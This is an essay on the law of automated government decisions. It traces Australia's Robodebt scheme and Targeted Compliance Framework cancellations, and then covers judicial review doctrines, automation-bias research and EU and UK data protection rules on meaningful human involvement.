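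The debt came to $2,924.28, plus a penalty of $291.10. Even without the penalty, the debt was $42 more than all the Austudy she had received for the period, because the calculation included a fortnight before her payments began. In September 2018 the Department took her tax refund of $1,709.87, and she found out the following January.

When she complained, the Department carried out a "quality compliance check". According to Victoria Legal Aid's *Written Submissions of the Applicant* (2019), her lawyers' argument to the court, an officer corrected the starting date but otherwise left the debt and penalty intact. The new demand was for $2,754.82. This second human check found a mistake in how the first officer had applied the rule, but did not address the rule itself.

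The Department used its legal powers to obtain records from Ms Amato's employer only after she sued. Using those and her bank's records, it concluded in August 2019 that she owed nothing. A news report reproduced in the AI Incident Database gives the recalculated figure as $1.48.

### What the government conceded

On 27 November 2019, shortly before the hearing in Amato v Commonwealth, the Federal Court made orders that both sides had agreed to. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, Justice Murphy (2021) summarised the orders as stating that the demand was invalid because the information before the decision-maker could not show that Ms Amato owed the debt. The Canberra Times' *Irrational government loses robodebt case in federal court* reports that the government also conceded that the penalty and the seizure of her refund were unlawful. Eight days before the orders, according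 to Pro Bono Australia, Centrelink had announced in an internal email that staff would in future base debts only on actual earnings in the relevant fortnights.

Consent orders carry less weight as precedent than a judgment after full argument, and these concerned one person's debt. But the Commonwealth made a similar admission in a class action on behalf of about 648,000 people, and in June 2021 Justice Murphy made a general declaration, again by consent. It covers people whose benefit depended on fortnightly income. A decision that such a person owed a debt was invalid if the Commonwealth had assumed, solely from averaged tax data, that the person earned more than they had reported, and had no other evidence for that assumption, such as evidence of steady earnings.

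The declaration does not mention computers and applies equally to a debt an officer calculated by hand in 2015, one the online system generated in 2016, and one an officer approved after two phone calls in 2018.

### Why approval added nothing

The legal argument behind these orders has three premises and a conclusion.

1. The law made a person's benefit depend on income in each fortnight.
2. An annual total divided by 26 does not prove what the person earned in a particular fortnight.
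3. No official had power to raise a debt without evidence capable of proving it.
4. An official who approved a debt that rested on averaging alone therefore added nothing to its legality.

The fortnightly test is hard to dispute. The Social Security Act had applied its income tests fortnightly since July 2010, because people need help when their earnings stop, even if they earned well six months before.

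The extracts in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* describe in-house legal advice from 2017 suggesting that the Department could act on averaged income "as a last resort" if a person had the chance to provide information and did not. The advice cited no statute or case for this. Silence may sometimes justify suspicion, but an official cannot learn from it which fortnights a person worked. Silence was also common and not particularly suspicious, since only about 40 per cent of people in the 2015 pilots made contact, and the Department was writing to former recipients at addresses that were often years old. As Victoria Legal Aid argued, treating silence as proof also reversed the burden of proof, because people had to show that they had been entitled to money they received years earlier.

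The limit on officials' power is the least explicit of the three in the Act. Section 1222A provides that a payment is a debt "if, and only if" the legislation expressly makes it one, and section 1223 makes it one where the person was not entitled to the payment. Neither section specifies how sure an official must be. Ms Amato's lawyers argued that the Act implicitly required an official to have a rational basis for finding a debt before demanding it. Officials are not courts and must often act on imperfect information, as the Commonwealth might have argued in reply. But the information still has to bear on the question, and the Act let officials obtain better information from employers. Because the Commonwealth conceded, no judge in Amato had to decide between these arguments. It conceded after the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, advised in September 2019 that aspects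 of averaging did not comply with the legislation.

If the premises are right, it makes no difference who approved the debt. An official has only the powers that the Act gives, and an official's approval is not evidence of anyone's wages. The lack of a human decision-maker was probably not the main legal problem, because Parliament had allowed automated decisions, though not debts without proof, long before Robodebt. The Attorney-General's Department dates section 6A, the deeming provision that lets computers make social security decisions, to 2001.

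### Could payslips have produced a lawful debt?

Officials could have done more than check the arithmetic. Suppose an official in the illustrative case obtains the payslips, and they show that Centrelink paid the benefit in one of the $2,000 fortnights. No benefit was due at that level of income, so the person owes $600. That debt can be lawful if the official also follows a fair procedure. Averaging would still have produced a debt of $5,200. The official has found a separate debt using different evidence, which does not make the averaged debt lawful.

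About 202,000 members of the class action had debts that the Department had largely assessed from payslips, bank statements and other information they supplied, some from the outset and some after first receiving an averaged debt. Their lawyers argued that these debts were tainted because people had supplied the information in response to an unlawful debt or a notice from the Robodebt system. Justice Murphy thought this claim more likely than not to fail, and described such debts as validly determined.

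Justice Murphy was approving a settlement, so he did not have to decide the point finally, but his view seems the better one because an accurate payslip shows what a person earned, whatever prompted them to produce it. The argument about taint has some merit, since the Department told people in its letters that they "need to" respond, although the letters were not formal notices under any power to demand information.

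The reply about payslips is therefore correct, but it is more an argument for evidence than for human approval. A program given accurate pay figures for each fortnight could presumably have found the same $600 debt under section 6A. People were useful because somebody had to obtain the records and interpret them.

The scheme was meant to avoid having officers review each file. The original plan covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. At the old rate of about 20,000 files a year, officers would have needed about 43 years to review them. The Department passed the work to recipients instead, although its website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some recipients' employers had also since gone out of business.

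The Commonwealth also argued that some people with averaged debts had in fact been overpaid, so it could keep what it had recovered from them. The parties settled before a court ruled on this.

### The people who checked the rule

Some officials did examine the rule before the scheme began. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, warned that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. In February 2015 the minister, Scott Morrison, signed a document recording the department's advice that the law would need to change. But the proposal that went to Cabinet the next month did not mention averaging and stated that no legislation was necessary.

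The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, traced how this happened and called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". It found that Mr Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled by not asking why the legal advice had apparently changed. It made 57 recommendations, including some on legislation for automation.

Outside checks also failed to stop the scheme. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in early 2017 and concluded in April that the scheme complied with the legislation. Officials at Social Services had given his office the 2014 legal advice, but falsely said that the Department of Human Services had since changed its plans to meet the lawyers' concerns. By the end of May 2017, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal had rejected averaging as the basis for a debt in about 29 cases, but the Commonwealth neither changed the scheme nor appealed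 to a court.

In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officers while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The Commission found no corrupt conduct by the other four people it investigated, including Mr Morrison.

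In 2014, the lawyers had found the defect by comparing the rule with the Act. Compliance officers had no instructions to make that comparison, and an officer who made it anyway could at most have declined to raise a particular debt. Only ministers and senior officials could stop the scheme or ask parliament to change the law.

### Refunds and settlements

The Commonwealth had unlawfully asserted at least $1.763 billion in debts against about 433,000 people and recovered about $751 million from some 381,000 of them. In 2020 it promised to cancel the debts and refund the money. In June 2021 Justice Murphy approved the first class-action settlement, which added $112 million, including legal costs, mostly as a substitute for interest. He saw little evidence at that stage that ministers or senior officials had actually known the scheme was unlawful.

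The royal commission then published thousands of documents that the class action's lawyers had not seen. In 2024 two members of the class, Nathan Knox and David Mandell, sought to appeal against the settlement, arguing that it had not adequately compensated people for the harm (Services Australia, *Notice of proposed settlement*, 2025). The new documents supported a claim of misfeasance in public office. For this civil wrong, an official must have known that an act was unlawful, or been recklessly indifferent to whether it was, and must have had a similar state of mind about the harm it would cause.

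The parties signed a second settlement in September 2025. Justice Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, approved it on 23 June 2026. On top of the earlier $112 million, the Commonwealth will pay up to $548.5 million: $475 million in compensation, up to $13.5 million in legal costs and up to $60 million for administration. People from whom the Commonwealth took money for an averaged debt can choose a fixed payment of $1,750 (or in some cases $1,000, if they prove a loss) or ask for an individual assessment. People whose debts were based from the start on their own payslips or similar records receive nothing.

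No court has tried the misfeasance claim, though Justice Beach thought it was stronger for the period from 2017, when the problems were well known. He set aside the orders approving the first settlement but left Justice Murphy's declaration in place.

SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the scheme's cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion. That roughly equals the cancelled debts plus the two settlements, so most of it is money the government had no lawful basis to demand.

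The litigation has not quite finished. The company that funded the appeal received $35 million of the compensation money, and Caulfield (2026), in *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*, reports that it has challenged its payout. In September parliament passed the OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026)

The compensation is exempt from income tests and tax. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that about 125,000 people are affected. According to estimates before the court in June, they should receive the fixed payments by February 2027 and the individually assessed ones by the end of July 2028.

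## When does an official's approval count as making the decision?

No compliance officer could make an averaged Robodebt debt lawful, because the Act allowed only one answer and the evidence did not support the debt. But where a statute gives a discretion, somebody has to choose between lawful outcomes. An official who does so can meet the objection that nobody exercised the discretion, even if a program suggested the result. It is hard to tell that official from one who merely signed. Judges cannot observe a decision-maker's thoughts, so they look for recognisable ways that a person can fail to use a discretion.

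### Signing without deciding

Under Australia's Administrative Decisions (Judicial Review) Act 1977, a court may set aside a decision if the official applied a rule or policy without regard to the merits of the case, which lawyers call fettering. It may also do so if the official exercised a personal discretion "at the direction or behest of another person", known as acting under dictation, or ignored a matter that the law required the official to consider. English judges have developed similar rules through case law.

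A government body can have a policy without fettering its discretion. In *British Oxygen v Board of Trade* (1971), a British government department could give grants towards new industrial equipment but refused to pay for any item that cost less than £25. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders at about £20 each and received nothing for them. The House of Lords upheld the refusal, because a department with many applications to handle may adopt a rule if it remains willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. Likewise, the senior officer who approves Mrs Pell's letter may apply the agency's $1,000 limit only if she is willing to depart from it. If she believes she must apply it, she fetters the discretion, however carefully she reads the file.

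The English case of *Lavender* (1970) comes closer to automated sign-off. A company wanted to dig gravel on farmland, and the housing minister had the final say on planning permission. He refused because the agriculture minister objected, and his policy for such land was to refuse unless any such objection was withdrawn. The High Court quashed the refusal because the housing minister had in effect let the agriculture minister decide. Kazim and Tomlinson (2023), in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, cite the case in suggesting that an official who follows a computer's prompt without reflection could be fettering a discretion. Dictation might be harder to argue under the Australian Act, because a program is not "another person". A claimant could rely on fettering instead, or show that a manager had told officers to approve every recommendation.

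The rule about relevant matters covers only what the statute expressly or implicitly requires the official to consider. In *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs v Peko-Wallsend* (1986), a leading Australian case, a minister decided on a land grant after reading his department's summary. The summary left out a mining company's submission about the location of its uranium deposit, which earlier ministers had received. The High Court held that the minister had failed to consider something he was bound to consider, even though he did not know it existed. An official may rely on a summary, but the decision is at risk if the summary omits an important fact that the law makes relevant.

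A sign-off screen summarises the file, so it can omit something relevant. Suppose Mrs Pell had mentioned her husband's funeral in a telephone call, and the screen did not display the clerk's note of it. If the Act obliges the officer to consider hardship, the officer would have failed to consider a relevant matter without being careless. If the agency had never heard of the funeral, Mrs Pell would have to argue that it should have asked.

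None of these rules prevents an official from agreeing with a recommendation. Ministers and senior officials have always relied on other people's work, and an officer may approve every letter in a queue because every letter was sound. The problem for a claimant is proof. Kazim and Tomlinson expect the simplest cases to be those with a visible omission, because the claimant can point to what the official missed without proving why. It is much harder to prove that officials habitually defer to a computer. The best evidence would probably be data on how often they depart from its prompts, which an agency may not collect, let alone publish.

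### From "must" to "may"

Officials under Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework made a real judgement about each case, but nobody exercised the discretion. Since 2018 the framework has governed penalties for people on unemployment benefits who miss appointments, job searches or other compulsory tasks. Government contractors called providers record the early failures as demerits. After five demerits, a person enters the "Penalty Zone" if Services Australia considers them capable of meeting the requirements. They lose one week's payment for the first failure there and two weeks' payment for the second. After a third, the payment stops, and they must wait four weeks and apply again.

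An official at Services Australia looked into each failure in the Penalty Zone and decided whether the person had a reasonable excuse. If the official rejected the excuse after a third failure and recorded this, the computer cancelled the payment. Under section 42AF(2) of the Social Security (Administration) Act, the Secretary "must" impose the penalty at that point, so the official had no further choice to make.

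On 8 April 2022 parliament changed "must" to "may". The government explained that a penalty might have no practical effect or might otherwise be the wrong response. For example, someone might miss a morning appointment with a provider and turn up later the same day. Since the change, a decision-maker who rejects a person's excuse must still decide whether cancellation is appropriate.

| | Law before 8 April 2022 | Law from 8 April 2022 | Practice from 8 April 2022 |
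|---|---|---|---|
| Did the person have a reasonable excuse? | Official decides | Official decides | Official decided |
| If not, is cancellation the right response? | Question does not arise | Someone must decide | Nobody decided |
| Cancellation | Follows automatically | Follows only if someone chooses it | Followed automatically |

The agencies did not change the software. In August 2025 the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the system had kept cancelling payments as soon as an official recorded a failure, and that the officials had not considered whether to cancel them. The Ombudsman concluded that the cancellations were contrary to law.

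The officials considered each person's excuse and reached a view on it, so they were not rubber-stamping. But they did not make the separate judgement of whether the person should lose four weeks' income. The Ombudsman noted section 6A, the deeming provision, and still found that nobody had exercised the discretion. This supports the stricter reading of the section, that it determines only who made a decision.

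The Ombudsman is not a court, and the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, which was responsible for the policy, had a partial defence. It had told the Ombudsman that the amendment was meant to "better reflect existing practice", and the government's explanatory memorandum also indicated that processes would not change. But the same memorandum described flexibility not to cancel, which officials could not use if the computer cancelled every time. The Department eventually accepted all the recommendations.

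The mistake began while officials were preparing the bill. The Department's policy staff assumed that its lawyers knew the process was automated, and the lawyers assumed that the policy staff understood what "may" would require. In April 2021 Services Australia asked for more detail about the removal of "must" and described a meeting as "critically important". Four days later the Department repeated by email that it did not expect processes to change, and the Ombudsman found no sign that Services Australia pursued the point.

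Later checks missed the problem for much the same reason as the second check of Ms Amato's debt. The Department's reviews focused on the content of decisions and gave little attention to whether the computer system matched the Act. Services Australia had a procedure for finding decisions that the legislation did not support, but it was based on the assumption that the automatic cancellations were lawful. Outside lawyers noticed the error in September 2023 while advising on something else. The Department received draft advice in March 2024 and stopped these cancellations on 4 July.

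In December, the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) reported 985 unlawful decisions affecting 964 people. The number "9642" in the text of the August report is 964 followed by a footnote mark. First Nations people made up 46 per cent of those who lost payments, compared with an average of 16 per cent of people using the same employment services. About a quarter of those affected had a recorded vulnerability, such as homelessness, mental illness or difficulty with reading. An official with discretion might well have thought those circumstances important.

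By 1 December 2025 the Department had recommended $936,124.80 in compensation for 651 people, and 604 of them had received $872,963.80, or about $1,445 each. It decided to compensate only people who would have kept their payments if somebody had exercised the discretion lawfully. Because no official considered that question at the time, its staff have to work out, up to three years later, what an official would have decided. The Ombudsman thought it unfair to expect job seekers to find old information to dispute the result, since the government had made the error.

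A second question on the screen might not have been enough, because an official who relied on the file alone would often have missed the fact that mattered. When the Ombudsman's staff observed Services Australia's interviews, the background information that providers had recorded looked minimal and generic. In the examples they reviewed, the outcome depended most on how well the job seeker could explain private difficulties to a stranger. In the three months to September 2024, 61 per cent of findings that a person could not meet the requirements were due to newly disclosed information.

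### How much must an official find out?

English law addresses decisions made on too little information through the duty to make reasonable inquiries, known as the *Tameside* duty after a case about grammar schools reported in 1977. Lord Diplock considered whether the education secretary had asked himself the right question, and then whether he had taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The Australian officials who cancelled job seekers' payments would have failed the first test, because they asked only about excuses.

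The second stage gives public authorities considerable latitude. Under the *Wednesbury* standard, named after a 1947 case, an English court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied that it had the necessary information. As Huq explains, the missing information must be so important that it was irrational to decide without it. The Court of Appeal added in *Balajigari* (2019) that the wider the discretion, the more it matters that the authority has the relevant information. The Australian duty is narrower. The High Court accepted in 2009 that an official may commit a jurisdictional error by failing to make an obvious inquiry about a critical fact that is easy to establish, but it has not recognised a general duty to inquire.

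Now suppose that Mrs Pell's agency uses a machine-learning program to rate hardship, and it rates hers as "low". The officer could inquire into Mrs Pell's circumstances, such as whether she has had any unusual expenses. The agency could also inquire into the program: whether anyone tested it on pensioners, how often it was wrong, and whether its data would include the cost of a funeral. Huq argues that the *Tameside* duty covers both kinds of inquiry when AI materially influences a decision.

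According to Huq, Paul Craig, the author of a leading English textbook on administrative law, thinks the duty should be more demanding where AI contributes significantly to a decision. Craig doubts that the *Wednesbury* standard is enough, and suggests closer review by the courts where AI puts fundamental rights or other important interests at risk. Huq replies that the existing standard is flexible enough, because the information a rational decision requires depends on the circumstances. If an authority relies heavily on a program, evidence of the program's reliability may become essential, and a court could then require more extensive inquiries without lowering its threshold for intervening.

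An agency that bought the program and never tested it would probably lose on either view. The disagreement matters more if the agency ran a modest test, perhaps on 200 old files, only a few of them from widowed pensioners, and was satisfied with the results. On Huq's approach, the claimant must show that no reasonable agency could have been satisfied. On Craig's, a judge could look more closely at whether the test was good enough for what was at stake.

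An English court could adopt Huq's approach more easily, because it requires no change in the law. But Craig has the better case where the agency holds all the information about how the program performs. A claimant who cannot see the test results will struggle to prove that relying on them was irrational, and the usual deference to an authority's judgement makes little sense if the authority never made a serious one. Neither approach requires each officer to investigate the software. The agency could test it properly once and tell its officers the results.

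### Two people and a face match

In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the duty to find out about the software came from section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, which applies in Great Britain and requires public authorities to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination. South Wales Police had been using cameras to scan faces in public places and software to compare them with a watchlist. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, brought a claim after the police used the system near him in Cardiff, once in a shopping street and once at a protest outside a defence exhibition.

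The police had not investigated whether the software produced more false matches for women or for people from ethnic minorities. They pointed out that nobody would act on a match unless two people, including at least one police officer, had looked at it and agreed. The lower court had found this safeguard important.

The Court of Appeal did not think human review answered the complaint about possible bias. The equality duty concerns how an authority reaches its decisions, so the police had to look into possible bias regardless of what happened to any particular match. People also make mistakes, especially in identifying faces, which is why English judges warn juries to be careful with eyewitness evidence. The manufacturer had refused to disclose details of the data used to train the software, citing commercial confidentiality. The court understood the refusal but held that it did not relieve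 the police of their duty, which they could not delegate.

The police broke the law because they had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased. The court did not find that it was. Bridges also succeeded on privacy and data protection grounds. Because the equality duty is specific and statutory, the judgment does not establish that a human check is useless against other objections, but its reasoning about process applies well beyond face recognition. An officer who compares two photographs can reject a false match, but cannot tell from them whether the software makes more false matches for Black women than for white men. Somebody has to collect hundreds or thousands of comparisons to find that out.

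### How well do people catch a machine's mistakes?

The judges in *Bridges* relied on the courts' long experience of mistaken witnesses. Psychologists have studied a more specific problem, automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. This bias can lead people to follow bad advice, or to overlook a problem because the computer gave no warning.

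In an influential paper, *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies that called for human oversight. He concluded that the vast majority of earlier research suggested people could not do what the policies expected of them. In one study, police in London judged a face recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often departed from computerised risk scores, but typically to detain people whom the system had recommended releasing, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Automation bias persisted after training and after explicit instructions to verify the output. Green argued that oversight policies therefore created a false sense of security and shifted the blame for bad systems to junior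 staff.

Other findings were less clear. Kazim and Tomlinson describe three Dutch experiments, with 2,854 participants in all, about whether to renew teachers' contracts. Participants were no more likely to follow a numerical prediction when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from a human expert. Civil servants, who took part shortly after a scandal about an algorithm used in childcare benefits, were less likely to follow the algorithm. These results are evidence against a special deference to computers, at least among people with little experience of them, but they do not show that officials are good at spotting errors.

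Whether people spot errors depends partly on the effort involved. In more recent research by Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026), participants (2,784 of them, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*) checked suggestions from an AI system. When they had to type in the right value as well as flag an error, they made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong suggestions. A bonus payment made no meaningful difference. The strongest predictor of performance was the participant's attitude to AI, and sceptics caught more errors. Many government systems probably also make it harder to correct a suggestion than to accept it. If Mrs Pell's officer can approve a letter with one click but has to write a paragraph to refuse it, the officer is likely to refuse too few.

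Even experts can fail to correct an automated system's errors. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts identical student work with a deliberately wrong score, labelled as coming from either a person or an AI system. When the score was too harsh, the experts' revised marks were 22 per cent further from the objective rating if the label was "AI". When it was too lenient, the label made no clear difference. If benefits officials behave in the same way, they will be least reliable at correcting a computer's decisions when those decisions are too harsh on the claimant.

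To test whether professionals would notice discrimination, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a fair AI system or a discriminatory one. The staff followed the advice in 55 per cent of cases, and they rejected the fair system's advice as often as the discriminatory system's. An agency therefore cannot prove that its officials are catching errors just by showing that they often disagree with the computer. The EU Policy Lab (2025), in its account of the experiment, reports that the fair system did reduce gender bias but did not eliminate it.

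Some people do much better. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the American public with cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point. Participants first made an identification on their own and then received advice, some of it wrong. Members of the public switched to a wrong answer on an AI system's advice in 9.0 per cent of cases, and cadets in 3.9 per cent. These rates are low, perhaps partly because participants had to answer before they saw the advice. An official who sees the computer's answer first has no view of her own to defend. The experiment also did not measure how often people missed a problem when the system gave no warning.

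People also seem less prone to automation bias when the work is familiar. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), a review of earlier research, found that many experiments had used online workers who knew little about the task and had no stake in it. When experts did tasks like those in their own jobs, automation bias was much weaker or did not appear.

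The best evidence in favour of human oversight comes from real child protection decisions in the United States. *Better Together?* (2025) used a field experiment with a sample of 4,681 to test giving an algorithm to the teams who decide which reports of harm to investigate. The teams could consult it alongside their usual information for a random selection of families, and did so in at least 73 per cent of decisions. Disparities in harm to children by race, ethnicity, gender and socioeconomic status fell by half when the algorithm was available.

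This seriously challenges Green's conclusion that human oversight does not work. But the teams already had a file and a decision to make, and the algorithm gave them more information, whereas Mrs Pell's officer has only the letter the program produced. The experiment also measured what happened to children, and good results do not establish that any particular decision was lawful.

A court also cannot infer from a percentage that a particular officer failed to think. The evidence is more useful for deciding what an agency should have foreseen. If an agency shows officials a finished answer, makes it slow to disagree and never tests whether they notice errors, it should expect that their approval may add little.

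### What Mrs Pell's officer would need

The officer first needs to know that the Act gives her a choice. If the screen offers only "approve", or if her instructions describe the $1,000 limit as a rule, she may never discover that she can write off a debt. She also needs the information the agency already holds about Mrs Pell, including the clerk's note of the telephone call. Finally, she needs to know roughly what the program took into account and how reliable it has been. She does not have to understand the code, but she should know that the program did not take funerals into account.

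The officer then needs time to consider whether repayment would cause Mrs Pell hardship. In *Carrascalao* (2017), the Full Court of Australia's Federal Court set aside the immigration minister's decisions to cancel two men's visas because he had spent at most 43 minutes on both cases together and could not have properly considered the material in that time. The High Court has since warned judges not to use the requirement of genuine consideration as a way of reviewing the merits, and no court has set a minimum time. A simple case may need only a few minutes. But an officer with four hundred letters to approve by five o'clock has about a minute for each, even if she works from ten without a break. That is barely enough to read the letter and leaves no time to read the file.

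Finally, she must be free to refuse. Her manager may give her a policy and ask her to explain departures from it, but may not tell her what to decide about Mrs Pell. Nor should she need the manager's permission to disagree with the program, since the Director delegated the power to her. If she has all this and concludes that Mrs Pell can afford to repay, the refusal to write off the debt is her decision, even though the program recommended the same thing. (Her approval still cannot cure the program's mistake about tax.)

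The agency may have to prove all this a year later, when the officer has forgotten the case. The timestamp of her click will show only when she approved the letter, so a sentence in her own words about the funeral would be much better evidence that she made a decision.

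## What do European and UK rules on human involvement require?

Administrative law requires Mrs Pell's officer to exercise the discretion that the Act gave her. In the European Union and the United Kingdom, the officer would also have to comply with data protection law, which governs what organisations may do with information about people. It has special rules for decisions based solely on automated processing. These rules do not apply if a person had a real part in the decision, which is known as meaningful human involvement. Even if an agency proves such involvement, the decision may still be unlawful.

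### Article 22 of the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. In *Explaining automated decision-making*, Rijo (2026) says that refusing a social benefit is a legal effect. Rijo traces the idea behind Article 22 to a 1978 French law that barred courts from assessing a person's behaviour solely by automated means.

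An agency cannot avoid Article 22 by having someone glance at the output. In guidelines first adopted in 2017, Europe's data protection authorities required human involvement to be more than "a token review". Although Article 22 describes a right, the Court of Justice of the European Union treats it as a prohibition, so an agency can break it even if the person concerned never objects.

The prohibition has three exceptions. A solely automated decision is allowed if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it and sets suitable safeguards. A benefits agency has no contract with Mrs Pell, and her consent would mean little when she needs the money, so a public agency will usually have to rely on a law. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health data.

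The safeguards include a right to obtain human intervention, to express one's point of view and to contest the decision. European guidance quoted by the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), requires the person who intervenes to have "appropriate authority and capability to change the decision".

The legal effect of an official's involvement therefore depends on when it happens. If she has a real influence before the decision takes effect, Article 22 does not apply. If she intervenes afterwards because Mrs Pell asks her to, she provides a safeguard, but the original decision was still solely automated and still needed an exception. An agency that lets a computer decide cannot meet that requirement by printing a helpline number on the letter.

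### Permission and safeguards

Article 22 of the GDPR expressly requires a right to human intervention where an organisation relies on contract or consent for an automated decision. For decisions that a law authorises, it mentions only "suitable measures". In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice held that these measures must include at least the rights to human intervention, to be heard and to challenge the decision. The law must also oblige the organisation to use appropriate statistical methods and minimise errors. The organisation must still comply with the GDPR's general principles, including accuracy, and have one of the regulation's ordinary grounds for processing personal data.

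Suppose an EU country had enacted the heating allowance Act. The Act does not mention computers, so Article 22 would prohibit the automatic demand for $1,200, even if the agency were willing to review it. If parliament then copied section 6A of Australia's social security legislation, the law would authorize automated decisions. But that section contains no safeguards, so the demand would remain prohibited unless another law supplied them. Even with those safeguards, the program's mistake about tax would remain.

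A dispute in Austria shows why a human decision-maker may not be enough either. The public employment service wanted to use an algorithm to sort job seekers into groups with high, medium and low prospects, which would affect the support they received. As Austria's Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof) set out in *Ro 2021/04/0010* (2023), the data protection authority objected that the service had no suitable statutory basis for processing the data and that the scores amounted to automated decisions under Article 22. The authority accepted that internal guidelines left the final decision to advisers, but said that the guidelines did not bind the service and that nobody could check compliance with them. Evidence that advisers really made the decisions would answer only the Article 22 objection.

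Galetta and Hofmann (2023), in *Evolving AI-based automation*, go further and argue that legislation should specify in some detail what an automated system may do. They doubt that a legislature can confine automation to decisions without discretion, as Germany's section 35a tries to do, because programmers inevitably build interpretations of the law into the software. Their doubt is reasonable, but the German rule still has a point because some decisions, such as a write-off for hardship, plainly involve discretion, even if lawyers would disagree about others.

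### When the score is already the decision

SCHUFA is a German company that estimates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. It told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but would not disclose which factors it used or how it weighted them, because these were trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

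The Court of Justice rejected that argument. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. The Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract with the person. Otherwise the law would have a gap. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score because it had not made the decision, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The Court left it to the German court to decide whether German law authorised the scoring.

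The ruling makes an official's final signature less useful to a public agency. If the agency buys fraud scores from a company and an official stops the payments of nearly everyone who scores above 80, the company's score may be the decision under Article 22, and the official cannot change that by signing. SCHUFA concerned contracts, so applying it to benefits extends the ruling, but the Court's reasons apply equally well to an agency that cannot explain a score it has bought.

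The position is less clear if the agency calculates the scores itself, because the Court was concerned about a gap between two organisations. The Austrian court nevertheless adopted the SCHUFA test in the employment service's case, as the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026) confirmed in a later ruling. Under that test, profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, counts as an automated decision if it decisively guides what happens next. According to DataGuidance's *Hamburg*, the city's data protection commissioner saw wider significance in SCHUFA, pointing out on the day of the judgment that organisations often use AI systems to prepare decisions, just as they use credit agencies.

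German courts have since worked out some of the details. In *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), the regional court in Bayreuth presumed that a business which pays for a credit agency's services relies heavily on its scores, unless there is evidence to the contrary. In *Kein Anspruch auf Unterlassung der Erstellung automatisiert verarbeiteter Scorewerte* (2025), however, the Munich court found that Article 22 gives no right to stop a company from calculating a score that nobody else receives, because such a score has no effect on the person.

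An agency can still show that its officials decide. PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* reports that Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that the employment service's advisers did more than approve the algorithm's results. They were trained to assess job prospects independently, could correct the algorithm's values, and interviewed each job seeker before making an assessment. The interview is probably the most persuasive evidence, because it gave the adviser information the algorithm did not have.

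A European Commission proposal would have moved Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The campaign group EDRi (2026) objected to the proposal. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed a draft compromise among the member states' governments that appeared to drop the change.

### The UK's rules since February 2026

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but on 5 February 2026 the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling.

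The new rules no longer prohibit most solely automated decisions. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* reports that the ICO describes this as a change from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards". Article 22C requires the organisation to tell people about significant solely automated decisions and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22B keeps tighter restrictions for sensitive data. Without explicit consent, an agency that uses health data in a solely automated decision generally needs both a law that requires or authorises the decision and a substantial public interest. Many decisions about disability benefits and care will therefore still need a specific legal basis. Even when it uses no sensitive data, a public body needs statutory authority to let a computer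 decide.

Under Article 22D, a minister may make regulations, with Parliament's approval, that treat certain kinds of case as having or lacking meaningful human involvement, much like a deeming provision. A minister could in principle declare that an official's click counts as meaningful involvement. The safeguards would then not apply to those cases, but an official who clicked without thinking would still have failed to exercise her discretion.

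The Act sets a lower standard for the intelligence services. Their decisions are "entirely" automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. An option to reject a decision would apparently be enough to avoid that classification, even if nobody used it. Parliament chose a stricter test for everyone else, which suggests that an opportunity to intervene is not itself meaningful involvement under Article 22A.

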